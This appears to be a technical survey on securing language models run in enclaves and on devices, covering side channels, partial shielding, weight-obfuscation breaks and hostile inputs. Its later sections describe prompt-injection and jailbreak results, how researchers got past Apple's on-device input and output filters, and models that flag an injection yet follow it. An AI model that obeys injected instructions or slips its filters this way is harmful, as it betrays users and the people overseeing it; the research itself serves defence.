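Lee and colleagues designed OTRO to keep the fast lookups of square-root ORAM without making users wait for the reshuffles. A tokenizer never changes its tables while running, so OTRO can use several copies without having to synchronise them.

For Llama 3.1 8B, OTRO keeps 29 copies, each in its own secret order. It uses one copy for 16,000 lookups, then reshuffles it in the background while using the next. This requires a buffer of 16,000 entries instead of 639, but the processor can search it in about two microseconds. OTRO also divides long prompts into chunks, so the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next.

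The results depend heavily on prompt length. For Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the wait for the first token with 2,000-word prompts, the shortest tested, was 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as without protection. With 100,000-word prompts, it was 2.4% to 4.1% shorter.

Hiding the lookups doesn't make a tokenizer faster. The unprotected version tokenized the whole prompt before the GPU started, while OTRO overlapped tokenization with the GPU's work. An unprotected tokenizer could do the same, so a fairer comparison would probably show a small slowdown for long prompts too.

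OTRO worked less well with Gemma 3 4B. The GPU processed this smaller model's prompts so quickly that the reshuffles couldn't keep up, and the wait remained 1.4 to 1.9 times as long for prompts of more than 16,000 words.

Protecting the output was much easier. Lee and colleagues used Circuit ORAM for the detokenizer, and the time between tokens stayed within 1% of the unprotected version. The defence took an extra 50 to 68 megabytes of memory.

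### What an observer can still learn

OTRO doesn't hide a prompt's length in bytes. The number of lookups is also visible and depends partly on the content, so OTRO adds dummy lookups until the total reaches a multiple of 1,600.

Lee and colleagues tested how much these two numbers reveal to a hypothetical attacker who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 real ones. Identifying the prompt takes log₂(20,000), or about 14.3 bits of information. If an observation leaves H bits unknown on average, the attacker's uncertainty equals that of choosing among 2^H equally likely prompts.

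| What the attacker sees | Bits revealed | Bits left unknown | Equivalent number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lookup, without protection | 14.29 | About 0 | 1 |
| Length and exact number of lookups | 12.69 | 1.60 | About 3 |
| Length and rounded number of lookups | 8.76 | 5.53 | About 46 |
| Length only | 8.75 | 5.54 | About 47 |

The dummy lookups therefore hide almost everything the count would reveal beyond the prompt's length. But length alone reveals a lot when the attacker has a list of candidate prompts, especially if the prompts are long, because long prompts seldom have exactly the same length. For prompts of more than 500 bytes, less than 1.1 bits remained unknown. An attacker could use the length to check whether somebody had submitted a particular document, though it would be far less useful for reading an unfamiliar message. A service could reduce the leak by padding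 prompts to a few standard lengths.

Lee and colleagues also prove that an attacker who sees every cache line the tables use can't tell which entries the tokenizer looked up. The proof assumes that standard cryptographic methods are secure, and it doesn't cover an attacker who measures instruction timing or the processor's branch predictor. One comparison in OTRO still contains a branch that depends on the text, but the developers could replace that branch with constant-access code.

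The tokenizer's working memory is another gap, because how the tokenizer processes a word can reveal the word's length and number of tokens. Lee and colleagues argue that the prompt's length already reveals this. That seems too generous, since the length of each word reveals much more than the total. Weiss and colleagues cite earlier research that inferred a model's output from the lengths of encrypted tokens sent over a network.

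A successful test of this kind shows that a defence closes one channel to a particular observer. OTRO stops the lookups that TDXRay exploited, but it doesn't protect an embedding table on the CPU or hide which neurons a program skips.

### Other ways to close the leaks

Researchers have suggested several other countermeasures, but have tested few of them against attacks on language models.

| Countermeasure | Leak it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
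|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate every neuron | Skipped weights, as in SparSEEty | Loses a speed-up of as much as 2× | Proposed |
| Give the decoder a private copy of its code library | Shared code that reveals when the detokenizer runs | Extra memory | Untested |
| Turn off simultaneous multithreading | Spying from another program on the same core | 25–35% of performance | Proposed |
| Reshuffle the detokenizer's table or restart the decoder | An attacker's map of the table | Extra work or slower responses | Proposed |
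| Alert the enclave to interruptions | Page faults | Extra work after interruptions; possible false alarms | Available for SGX; proposed for TDX |
| Include the encryption key's number in cache labels | TDXRay's cache measurements | New processors | Proposed |

Calculating every neuron is the most certain of these defences, because the program then reads the same weights for every token. Jo and colleagues also suggest storing the neurons' weights in a secret random order in an encrypted file. This adds less overhead, but an attacker who can send prompts could learn which locations go with which tokens. Encrypting the file without changing the order wouldn't help, because the host can still see which part of the file the decoder loads into which part of memory.

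A private code library would remove the signal that Weiss and colleagues used to time their measurements, but a spy program might find another, such as the regular rhythm of the output. Turning off multithreading is more reliable because this attack depends on it. However, doing so slows the whole PC, and an app can't normally make that choice for its user.

The detokenizer's table would need frequent reshuffling, because Weiss and colleagues could learn a new arrangement in about six minutes. Reshuffling it once a day would leave the decoder exposed for most of the day.

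### Detecting an attack from inside the enclave

An enclave can also watch for signs that somebody is monitoring it. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a proposal on a forum run by the blockchain research company Flashbots, describes an early defence of this kind for Intel's enclaves, called T-SGX. It used a processor feature that cancels a group of instructions if a page fault occurs, without notifying the operating system of the fault. Intel later disabled the feature on many processors because of a security bug, so T-SGX stopped working on them.

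AEX-Notify, which Intel and academic researchers introduced for SGX in 2023, runs some of the enclave's own code after each interruption. That code can shut the enclave down or load all the sensitive pages before continuing, so that the next access reveals less. AEX-Notify can't detect page faults caused by a hypervisor when the enclave runs inside a virtual machine. The forum proposal is to add an equivalent to TDX. Only Intel could do this, because the processor accepts only Intel-signed code for that layer.

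*ShieldMMU* (2025) describes a different approach for SGX that detects altered page-table entries and restores them before they cause a fault. For TDX, Hornetz and colleagues suggested, but did not build, a monitor inside the virtual machine that looks for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses.

Such a monitor needs a threshold, and an attacker can try to stay below it. Jo and colleagues caused about 12,320 page faults per token when they watched every neuron in Gemma-7b's first layer. When they watched only 100 well-chosen neurons, they caused about 82 faults per token and still recovered the text. A low threshold might catch that attack, but it would also produce more false alarms when the host moved memory for ordinary reasons. Even a correct alarm may come after the attacker has read part of the prompt.

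Hardware changes could remove the signal altogether. TDXRay can detect whether a line is in the cache because the processor doesn't store two lines with the same address but different encryption keys. Hornetz and colleagues propose letting both lines stay in the cache, or making every attempt by the host to read protected memory look like a cache miss. Neither change would stop the host from observing page faults.

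### Choosing a defence for a phone or PC

None of these measurements was made on a phone, and OTRO's design suits a server better. Its 29 copies take 1.6 gigabytes, more than all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B in 8-bit form. Its dummy lookups also add proportionally the most work to short messages. A 20-word message needs about 350 real lookups, which OTRO would round up to 1,600.

A tree-based tokenizer would be a better fit, since Lee and colleagues reduced one to 69 megabytes for Llama 3.1. Based on their measurements, tokenizing 400 words would take roughly 50 milliseconds on their server. Both the tokenizer and the model would run more slowly on a phone. On TZ-LLM's test board, Llama-3-8B needs about 13 seconds to process a 512-token prompt even with the NPU, so the user might not notice the added delay from tokenizing.

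For very short messages, even reading the whole table on every lookup might be practical. The 350 lookups would read about 2.3 gigabytes in total, roughly as much as the 1B model reads to produce two tokens. This approach would need much less code than ORAM, and the code would be easier to check for mistakes.

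## Attacks on decoders split between an enclave and an ordinary processor

The defences described so far assume that the whole decoder runs in an enclave, but many designs keep only a small part of it there because device enclaves have little memory and most can use only the CPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times for running an entire neural network in an enclave.

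Partial shielding is a compromise in which the enclave keeps the secrets and the light calculations, while an ordinary GPU or NPU does the heavy matrix multiplications on disguised data. According to Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, multiplying by weights accounts for about 66% of a language model's arithmetic, and the multiplications within attention account for another 25%. That leaves less than a tenth for the enclave.

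### Hiding the input with a mask

Suppose that the enclave holds a list of numbers x and needs the product Wx. It can get the GPU to do the work without showing it x:

1. The enclave picks a list of random numbers r, called a mask, and sends x + r.
2. The GPU returns W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr.
3. The enclave subtracts Wr, which it has stored in advance, and keeps Wx.

The enclave first converts all the numbers to integers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around on a clock. If every r is equally likely, every x + r is too, so the sum the GPU receives reveals nothing about x.

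The enclave must never use the same r twice. If it sends x₁ + r and later x₂ + r, anyone watching can subtract one from the other and get x₁ − x₂. An attacker who knows x₁ can then compute x₂.

A fresh mask needs a fresh Wr, and calculating Wr takes as much work as calculating Wx, the work that masking was meant to move out of the enclave. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, timed the calculation of Wr for one large matrix in each layer of Llama-3 8B. The matrix takes up 224 megabytes in the integer form that masking requires, and multiplying by it in an enclave took more than 70 milliseconds. Repeating this for all 32 layers adds over two seconds to every token.

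### Building masks from a few secret vectors

Some designs avoid this cost with a shortcut. When the enclave starts, it picks a small number K of secret lists, n₁ to n_K, and stores each one with its product, Wn₁ to Wn_K. For each new input it picks random numbers α₁ to α_K and calculates

r = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

Wr = α₁(Wn₁) + … + α_K(Wn_K).

With K = 10, this takes 0.7 megabytes and 0.23 milliseconds per layer for Llama-3 8B. Every mask is different, but each is a combination of the same ten lists.

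For example, suppose each list has three numbers and the two secret lists are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Adding three times the first list to the second gives the mask (3, 1, 7). Adding twice the first to five times the second gives (2, 5, 9).

An attacker can see these masks by giving the enclave an input of all zeros, because 0 + r is just r. The attacker doesn't know the secret lists but can look for a rule of the form "third number = a × first + b × second". The two masks give

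3a + b = 7 and 2a + 5b = 9,

so a = 2 and b = 1. Every later mask will obey the same rule, which means that 2r₁ + r₂ − r₃ is always zero. If the attacker applies this formula to a masked input x + r, the mask disappears and 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ remains.

In this example, the attacker recovers only one combination of the three numbers in x. In Llama-3 8B, x has 14,336 numbers and the masks cover only ten dimensions, so the attacker recovers almost everything about x.

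### Recovering the weights

Saini and colleagues used this weakness to attack a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, a 2024 design that protects weights by shuffling them. The GPU can use a shuffled matrix only if the numbers in x arrive in the matching order, so the secret order works as a key. The GPU's owner can see x before the enclave shuffles it, so the enclave adds a mask to stop the owner from working out the order by comparing the two versions.

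The attacker first sends the enclave slightly more than K lists of zeros and learns the rule that the shuffled masks follow. The attacker then sends a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and uses the rule to find where the shuffle moved the 1.

Suppose the masks in the example are already in shuffled order and the enclave returns (4, 3, 12). The formula gives 2 × 4 + 3 − 12 = −1. A 1 in the first position would have given 2, and a 1 in the second position would have given 1, so the shuffle must have moved it to the third. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order, and the attacker can then unshuffle the weights and move on to the next layer.

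| Model | Inputs sent per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, recovering these shuffles for all 32 layers of Llama-3 8B would take about 3.3 hours on a single processor thread. The stolen copy scored 82.34% on a set of maths problems, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the shielded version.

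These attacks ran on simulations of the protocols. Saini and colleagues argue that TransLinkGuard would need the shortcut to run a large model at a reasonable speed, and their timings support this, but they don't show that its designers specified the shortcut.

Simple countermeasures didn't work. Using a random subset of the secret lists for each mask only increased the number of samples the attacker needed. Increasing K slowed the attack in proportion, but a 128-megabyte enclave can hold a K of at most about 56. Rejecting inputs of all zeros probably wouldn't help either, because the attacker could send the same ordinary input several times and subtract the results. That would leave only differences between masks, which obey the same rule.

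The attacker has to interfere with what the enclave receives. Wang, Dong and colleagues, like several other designers, assume that the user follows the protocol and only observes, which seems an optimistic assumption about someone trying to steal a model.

### Getting past the enclave's checks

An attacker who controls the GPU might also make it return wrong answers. Soter (2022) and TSQP (2025) try to catch this by mixing the real inputs with test inputs for which the enclave already has the answers. To save time, they build every test input from a small fixed set, which has ten members in Soter.

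The attacker can't ask for the test inputs alone, so Saini and colleagues collected two groups of messages from the enclave. The real inputs in the two groups were unrelated, but the test inputs in both were combinations of the same ten lists. The overlap between the groups revealed the space that contains every test input. The attacker can then answer anything inside this space correctly and alter its answers to everything else.

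Once the researchers had collected enough messages, they could tell test inputs from real ones every time. A compromised host could use this to change a decoder's words while the enclave reported no problem. However, the simulation drew its "real" inputs at random from a bell curve. Inputs from an actual language model may share patterns, which would make the overlap larger than the secret space and the attack less exact.

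Both attacks would work even if the enclave had no bugs or side channels, and attestation would still succeed. Arm or Intel couldn't patch the problem, because the mistake is in the developer's algebra.

### What the exposed weights reveal

Before designers began to disguise weights, many left part of the model exposed and assumed it would be of little use without the rest. Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023 on image-recognition models split in five ways. They took a public model with the same structure, copied in whatever they could recover from the exposed part, and trained the result on a small amount of data labelled by the victim model.

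For one model that sorts pictures into 100 categories, the attacker's copy was right 15.4% of the time when the enclave held the entire model and 81.6% of the time when there was no protection. Against the five designs that kept only part of the model in the enclave, the copy's accuracy ranged from 70.1% to 79.3%. One of the five, ShadowNet, disguised its exposed weights, but the researchers recovered 95% of them.

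Companies usually start from a public model and train all of it on private data, so the private information spreads through every layer. The researchers also found no reliable rule for how much of a model to shield. When they protected one model by enclosing its last layers, they had to enclose all of its calculations for two datasets but only 39% for another.

Their own design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves the public part unchanged outside the enclave and uses the private data to train only small added parts, which stay inside. On average, the attacker's copy was 1.23 times as accurate as a copy made with the whole model inside the enclave, compared with 3.76 to 4.28 times for the older designs.

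Choosing which parts to shield is harder with language models because, as *SecureInfer* (2025) points out, they spread sensitive information across layers, attention heads and token positions. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shields only the most sensitive private adapters, because moving data in and out of the enclave takes too long. The developer must therefore again judge which private weights are safe to expose.

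### Disguising the weights

Other designers disguise all the large matrices and put them on the GPU. They have mostly used operations that take little computation to undo, such as shuffling a matrix's columns or multiplying each column by a secret number.

A column of numbers can be drawn as an arrow, and *Game of Arrows* shows that these operations don't change the arrow's direction. Shuffling moves the arrow to another place in the matrix, and multiplying changes only its length. Training on private data doesn't change the direction much either, so an attacker can match the arrows with those of the public model.

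Suppose a private column is (3, 4) and the enclave doubles it to (6, 8). The public model contains the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4, −3). The cosine similarity with (6, 8) is 0.9996 for the first and 0 for the second, so the attacker knows the private column came from the first.

Wang, Dong and colleagues matched over 98% of columns this way. They then proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that also changes the directions. It replaces each column w with

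pw + qv,

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and v is a secret list that all the columns share. The enclave can undo this cheaply because it needs only one extra product, between the input and v.

ArrowCloak's designers also argued that removing the disguise amounts to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, explain that the argument fails because the designers only rewrote their formula to look like that problem. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors.

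Liu and colleagues then broke ArrowCloak in practice. Because every column contains a multiple of the same vector v, a standard calculation can find v's direction from the disguised matrix alone. The attacker removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns, then matches what remains. The attack matched every column of BERT, a small language model, in 11.5 seconds. The recovered model agreed with the original on 99.5% of test sentences. The attacker didn't have to send the victim model any inputs.

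Using several shared lists instead of one doesn't solve the problem. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) proposed a disguise of this type and reported a slowdown of 1.49 times, compared with 112 times for running the whole model in the enclave. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) broke that disguise and four other designs.

They tested their attack on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacker's copy on ten combinations of model and task.

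| Protection | Accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.1% |
| NNSplitter (changes a few weights) | 90.5% |
| TSQP (rescales columns) | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard (shuffles) | 90.6% |
| LoRO (adds a few shared lists) | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak (rescales, adds a shared list and shuffles) | 90.3% |
| All four types of disguise together | 90.0% |
| Whole model in the enclave | 62.5% |

Some designs change the disguise on the weights every few uses to try to make attacks harder, but each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues needed four such views to separate the weights from the shared lists.

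All the tasks in the table involve sorting text or pictures into categories, so the results don't measure the quality of the text a stolen decoder would generate, although near-complete recovery of the weights suggests that it would be good. The attack needs the public model that the company started from. A company that trained its model from scratch would avoid this attack but not the one on precomputed masks, which needs no public model.

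Zhou and colleagues propose a new disguise that mixes several columns together and does the same to the rows. It reduced the average accuracy of the attacker's copy to 62.2%, about the same as with full enclosure. However, they tested it only against their existing attack, which they didn't adapt to the new design, and ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was built to stop. They don't claim that the new disguise is secure in general.

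The newest designs have had less scrutiny. *MirageNet* (2026) keeps its decryption keys in the enclave and aims to leave an attacker no better option than querying the model from outside. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues say that existing schemes are either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and they propose one intended to be both secure and fast. None of the three 2026 attack studies tested either design.

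### What a repair would cost

Fresh masks would stop Saini and colleagues' attacks, but in their test with a 128-token prompt, the user would wait 187 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.6 seconds with precomputed masks.

They suggest that a trusted server could send the device single-use results instead. If the enclave generates r itself from a short shared key, the server has to send only Wr. For the one matrix per layer that they masked in Llama-3 8B, this is about half a megabyte per token. A fast connection can handle that, but the model would no longer work offline for long.

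A device could also prepare masks while it was idle. At the speed Saini and colleagues measured on a server, eight hours would produce enough masks for about 13,000 tokens, and the results would fill 6.7 gigabytes of encrypted storage. A phone would take longer. Saini and colleagues didn't test this, but it might suit someone who asks a few questions a day.

Even with fresh masks, the disguised weights would remain on the GPU, where an attacker could compare their directions with those of a public model's weights. Adding a completely random matrix R to the weights W would hide them well, but the enclave would then have to calculate the effect of R on every input. As with fresh masks, this takes as much work as using W itself.

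Adding more shared lists leads to the same result. For an n-by-n matrix, undoing m shared lists takes about 2mn multiplications per token, while the full product takes n², so the saving disappears when m reaches n/2. Liu and colleagues found that 512 lists reduced the recovered BERT's agreement with the original to 48%, which is no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. With that many lists, the enclave did about as much arithmetic as it would have done running those layers itself.

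Even the disguises that require little computation can be slow in practice, because data has to move between the enclave and the GPU at every layer. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one layer of BERT took 903 milliseconds with their new disguise. The GPU's calculations took about 5 milliseconds, moving data took 312, and preparing and removing the disguise took most of the rest. The prototype used Python and a slow type of connection, so a commercial version should be much faster.

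Running the whole decoder inside the enclave avoids all these attacks, and it doesn't have to cause the slowdowns of 50 and 112 times. TZ-LLM brings the NPU under the secure world's control and decodes at nearly full speed. On a phone where this is possible, shielding only part of the decoder adds considerable risk for little gain. Most PCs don't have that option, because GPU enclaves are largely limited to recent NVIDIA server hardware.

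For those PCs, TEESlice's approach is the best founded because it exposes only public weights, so an attacker who matches them with a public model learns nothing new. TEESlice must still protect the data that passes between the enclave and the GPU, and Saini and colleagues list it among the designs that would need precomputed masks to run a large language model efficiently.

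## Hostile inputs that reach the decoder through its normal entrance

Running the whole decoder inside an enclave doesn't protect it from hostile input. A phone assistant that summarises email has to read every message, including one from an attacker who has never touched the phone.

An enclave guarantees which code runs, but not that the code behaves well on every input. If an email contains an instruction to add a link to a fake bank website and the model follows it, the attestation is still valid because the hardware ran the right program with the right weights. Forough and colleagues point out that the attestation also stays valid if somebody poisoned the weights during training, because the enclave measures the poisoned weights and runs them unchanged.

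A language model receives commands and data as one sequence of tokens, whereas ordinary programs keep them separate. Checking who sent an email doesn't help much, since a genuine sender can still include a harmful instruction. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out confidential data without the user doing anything.

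Hostile inputs can also exploit a bug in the code that reads them, or use up the device's time and memory.

### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection means putting instructions for a model into content it was only supposed to read. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested 94 attack prompts on ten small models with no added defences. The prompts came from Reddit, GitHub, public datasets and research papers, and some were jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules.

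| Model | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% |
| Six models with 3 to 7 billion weights | 0% |

The larger models may be vulnerable despite these zeros. After no successes in 94 attempts, the true success rate for similar prompts could still be about 3%. The prompts were also already known, and nobody had tailored them to the models.

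A tailored attack did much better against Apple's on-device model, which has about three billion weights. Apple runs one filter on the model's input and another on its output, and apps apparently can't reach the model without going through both. In *Rotten Apples*, researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, describe how they got past these filters. They used an optimisation program to find text that makes the model follow whatever instruction accompanies it. They then disguised the forbidden output so that the filter missed it but the user's screen displayed it normally.

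The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials, each of which combined a task, such as correcting spelling, with harmful text and an unrelated Wikipedia passage. RSAC estimates that consumers had at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple's AI features by December 2025. The researchers told Apple about the attack in October 2025, and Apple added protections in March 2026. RSAC gives no success rate for the attack against the system with those protections.

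Injections found on real web pages work less often. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models and found that small ones followed 4.2% of these injections, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for closed-source ones. Small models also pointed out only 4.8% of the attacks, while closed-source models pointed out 25.1%. Some models warned the user about an injection and then followed it anyway.

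Defences can reduce the risk, but some also stop the model from doing its job. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) presents new attacks on AI agents, which succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence. The table shows three defences that reduced this figure.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Plans the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text | 2.5% | 27.5% |
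| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa | Uses a small classifier to flag suspicious text | 7.5% | 40% |

PromptArmor offers the best balance in this test. The percentages are consistent with 40 test cases, so the difference between PromptArmor and CaMeL in blocking attacks may be only two cases. SecAlign, which trains the model itself to resist injections, had no effect on the new attacks. None of these tests used a small on-device model, and PromptArmor's extra language model could use much of an enclave's memory.

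### Altered pictures and sounds

An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often imperceptible, that make a model misread it. Suppose that a model calculates a score by multiplying each number in a picture by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker changes every number by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing each number by 0.02 in the right direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the score by about 30. Such a small change in the colours would be hard to notice. Real models are more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate which way to change each number.

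Attackers can also hide instructions in audio. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this with speech recordings on Voxtral-Mini, a small audio model with public weights. With ten-second recordings, the injection succeeded at least 87% of the time. The attack worked slightly better when the model chose tokens less randomly.

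An attacker may be able to reuse the same noise across many recordings. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) presents one reusable noise pattern for each target phrase, such as "Unlock the door". When the patterns were added to recordings from datasets that hadn't been used to create them, the average success rate ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%, depending on the phrase. The attack targets only the encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers for the language model, so a company that combined a public encoder with a secret language model might still be exposed.

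A hostile input can mislead a model even when the model also receives unaltered information. When *SoundBreak* (2026) altered only the soundtracks of videos, a model's accuracy at answering questions about the videos fell from 95.6% to 3.9%.

Apple's exclaves keep microphone recordings away from the main operating system, but they would deliver an altered recording to the model just as reliably as a normal one.

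### Whether secret weights help

Hiding the weights should make adversarial examples harder to calculate. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) describes PELTA, which hides some of a model's layers in an enclave for this purpose. *TensorShield* (2025) describes a design meant to leave an attacker with only the model's final answers.

An attack that uses the model's weights is called a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can send the model many test inputs and learn from its answers, or calculate changes to an input on a similar model and hope they also work on the target (*HQA-VLAttack*, 2026).

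In the example above, suppose the attacker uses a similar model to guess which way to change each number and is right 60% of the time. If all the weights are the same size, the wrong guesses cancel two-thirds of the right ones, but the score still rises by a fifth of the maximum, or about 6, which could be enough to change the answer.

Success rates for transferred attacks vary widely:

- White-box attacks in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) succeeded nearly 100% of the time.
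- In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), examples made on one version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, fooled another version about 84% of the time. They fooled a less similar model, ALBEF, only 32% to 50% of the time.
- Success fell by about 20% and 30% for the two methods in *ADVEDM* (2025) when the researchers moved to commercial models they knew nothing about. Those models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which are now old.
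- *DarkLLM* (2026) includes tests of an earlier method, M-Attack, which got commercial models to give the attacker's chosen description of a picture in 34% to 66% of cases.

Hiding the weights can therefore prevent many attacks, but a defence that fails a third of the time isn't much use against someone who can keep trying. Hiding them works best when no similar model is public. Companies that adapt a public model such as Llama or Gemma give the attacker a very good substitute, and others use the public model unchanged, so the attacker already has the weights.

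Secrecy can also fail on the device itself. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) found that models developers had released as black boxes still contained their structure and weights. An enclave could fix that, unless the company also gives out the weights another way. Apple's toolkit for customising its on-device model included "model assets" that matched a particular version, though Apple doesn't say whether these were the full weights. Apple has since stopped supporting this kind of customisation, according to a reply on its developer forum (*Adapter Training Toolkit*).

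RSAC doesn't explain how its researchers tailored their attack text to Apple's model, so their 76% success rate doesn't establish how much keeping the weights secret helps.

An attacker without a similar model can send test inputs to the decoder instead, though this is slower. In the simplest version, the attacker changes one number in the picture at a time and checks whether the score rises. This takes 150,529 attempts for the picture above, including one for the original, or about 42 hours at one per second. Practical attacks use more efficient strategies. A decoder that returns only text reveals less than one that returns scores, but an attacker who buys the same phone can send it test inputs for weeks.

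Some models are even easier to reach. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that Chrome installs a language model on PCs and that any secure website can run it without asking permission or facing a limit on requests.

### Bugs in the code that reads the input

An attacker can also use a prompt or picture to attack the software that prepares it for the model. The earlier attacks on Windows enclaves relied on the host program passing bad addresses. This attack can work even when the host calls the right function with the right address and length, because the harm comes from the content.

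Many of these bugs involve sizes. If a program stores a size in eight bits, it can count only up to 255, so adding 10 to 250 wraps around to 4. The program may then set aside four bytes of memory and copy 260 bytes into them, overwriting whatever comes next. Real programs can store larger sizes, but an attacker can supply sizes large enough to cause the same error.

The table shows recent flaws in software for running models and in a phone's audio decoder. The details come from OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) and *CVE-2026-7482* (2026); *CVE-2026-27940* and *CVE-2026-22778* from NVD, the US vulnerability database; *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute; and Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding unknown security flaws.

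| Software | Hostile input | What an attacker may gain | Fixed version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp's tokenizer | Text | Corrupts memory | b5721 |
| llama.cpp's model loader | Model file | Writes chosen data past the end of a buffer | b8146 |
| llama.cpp's saved conversations | Saved key-value cache | Corrupts weights or runs code | After b9058 |
| Ollama's model loader | Model file | Reads the server's memory | 0.17.1 |
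| vLLM's media handling | Picture or video | Runs code on the server | 0.14.1 |
| Dolby's audio decoder on the Pixel 9 | Audio message | Runs code on the phone | 5 January 2026 |

The tokenizer flaw is especially relevant because TZ-LLM runs llama.cpp in TrustZone's secure world. A tokenizer has to process every prompt, so its developers can't prevent the problem by accepting text only from trusted people.

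Model files are easier to control because a company can sign its model and have the enclave check the signature before any complicated code reads the file. This check would be useful even after an update, since an update may not fully fix a flaw. The 2026 flaw in llama.cpp's model loader, for example, bypassed an incomplete fix for a similar flaw from 2025.

Saved conversations need the same kind of check. Exploiting the llama.cpp flaw requires permission to write to the folder that holds them. When an enclave relies on the normal operating system for storage, an attacker who controls that system already has this permission.

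A bug in Ollama, a popular program for running local models, could reveal a lot of data without letting the attacker run any code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* lists passwords for online services, system prompts and users' conversations among the data at risk. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet.

In vLLM, which companies use to run models on servers, the attack combined two bugs. An error message revealed a memory address, which cut the number of guesses needed to find the right location from four billion to about eight. A bug in the code that decodes JPEG 2000 images then let the attacker run commands. A default installation doesn't require a login, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026).

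New AI features can also expose old decoders to attack. Google Messages automatically transcribes incoming audio messages, so the phone decodes them before the user opens them. The software can use every audio decoder on the device, including Dolby's, although messages almost never use Dolby's formats.

After three weeks of preparation, Project Zero took less than two days to find the Dolby bug, then eight person-weeks to turn it into a working attack. A second bug, in a driver, gave the attacker control of the kernel. Samsung released the first Android fix for the Dolby bug 139 days after Project Zero reported it to Dolby, and Google fixed Pixel phones 54 days later (Project Zero).

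### What a bug inside the enclave exposes

If the vulnerable code runs outside the enclave, an attacker who takes it over can read and alter the input passing through it but can't directly read the model's weights. If the code runs inside, next to the model, the attacker may get the weights, the conversation and any keys in the enclave's memory. The enclave may still protect the rest of the device, depending on its design.

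An enclave may have to read other data besides the user's input. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it may contain software for contacting a key server or looking up internet addresses, and that a hostile host can send that software malformed replies. They recommend including as little third-party code as possible, which is difficult for a decoder that has to accept many types of image, audio and document.

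Attestation can't reveal an unknown bug in the approved code. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle Apple's larger AI requests. Before sending data, an iPhone verifies that a server runs only software Apple has published. But the published start-up program didn't check where it put files as it unpacked them, so an attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full privileges. The function that should have checked this part of the configuration was empty. Sentry's researcher used the bug on a test system to redirect the server's telemetry.

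This attacker needs far more access than someone who sends a prompt. Apple paid Sentry's researcher $150,000 for the discovery.

### Running out of time or memory

An input can be harmful simply because it takes too much work to process. At 16 bits per number, each token adds 32 kilobytes to Llama 3.2 1B's key-value cache. A 100,000-token document would need about 3.3 gigabytes of cache, more than twice the size of the model's weights in 8-bit form.

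Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a prompt ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. A hostile document might also cause the model to keep generating text. At 50 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of output would occupy the decoder for more than three minutes.

These are calculations, not measured attacks on an enclave. The evidence for model files is more direct. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (May 2026) reported that malformed files could exhaust memory in llama.cpp's parser.

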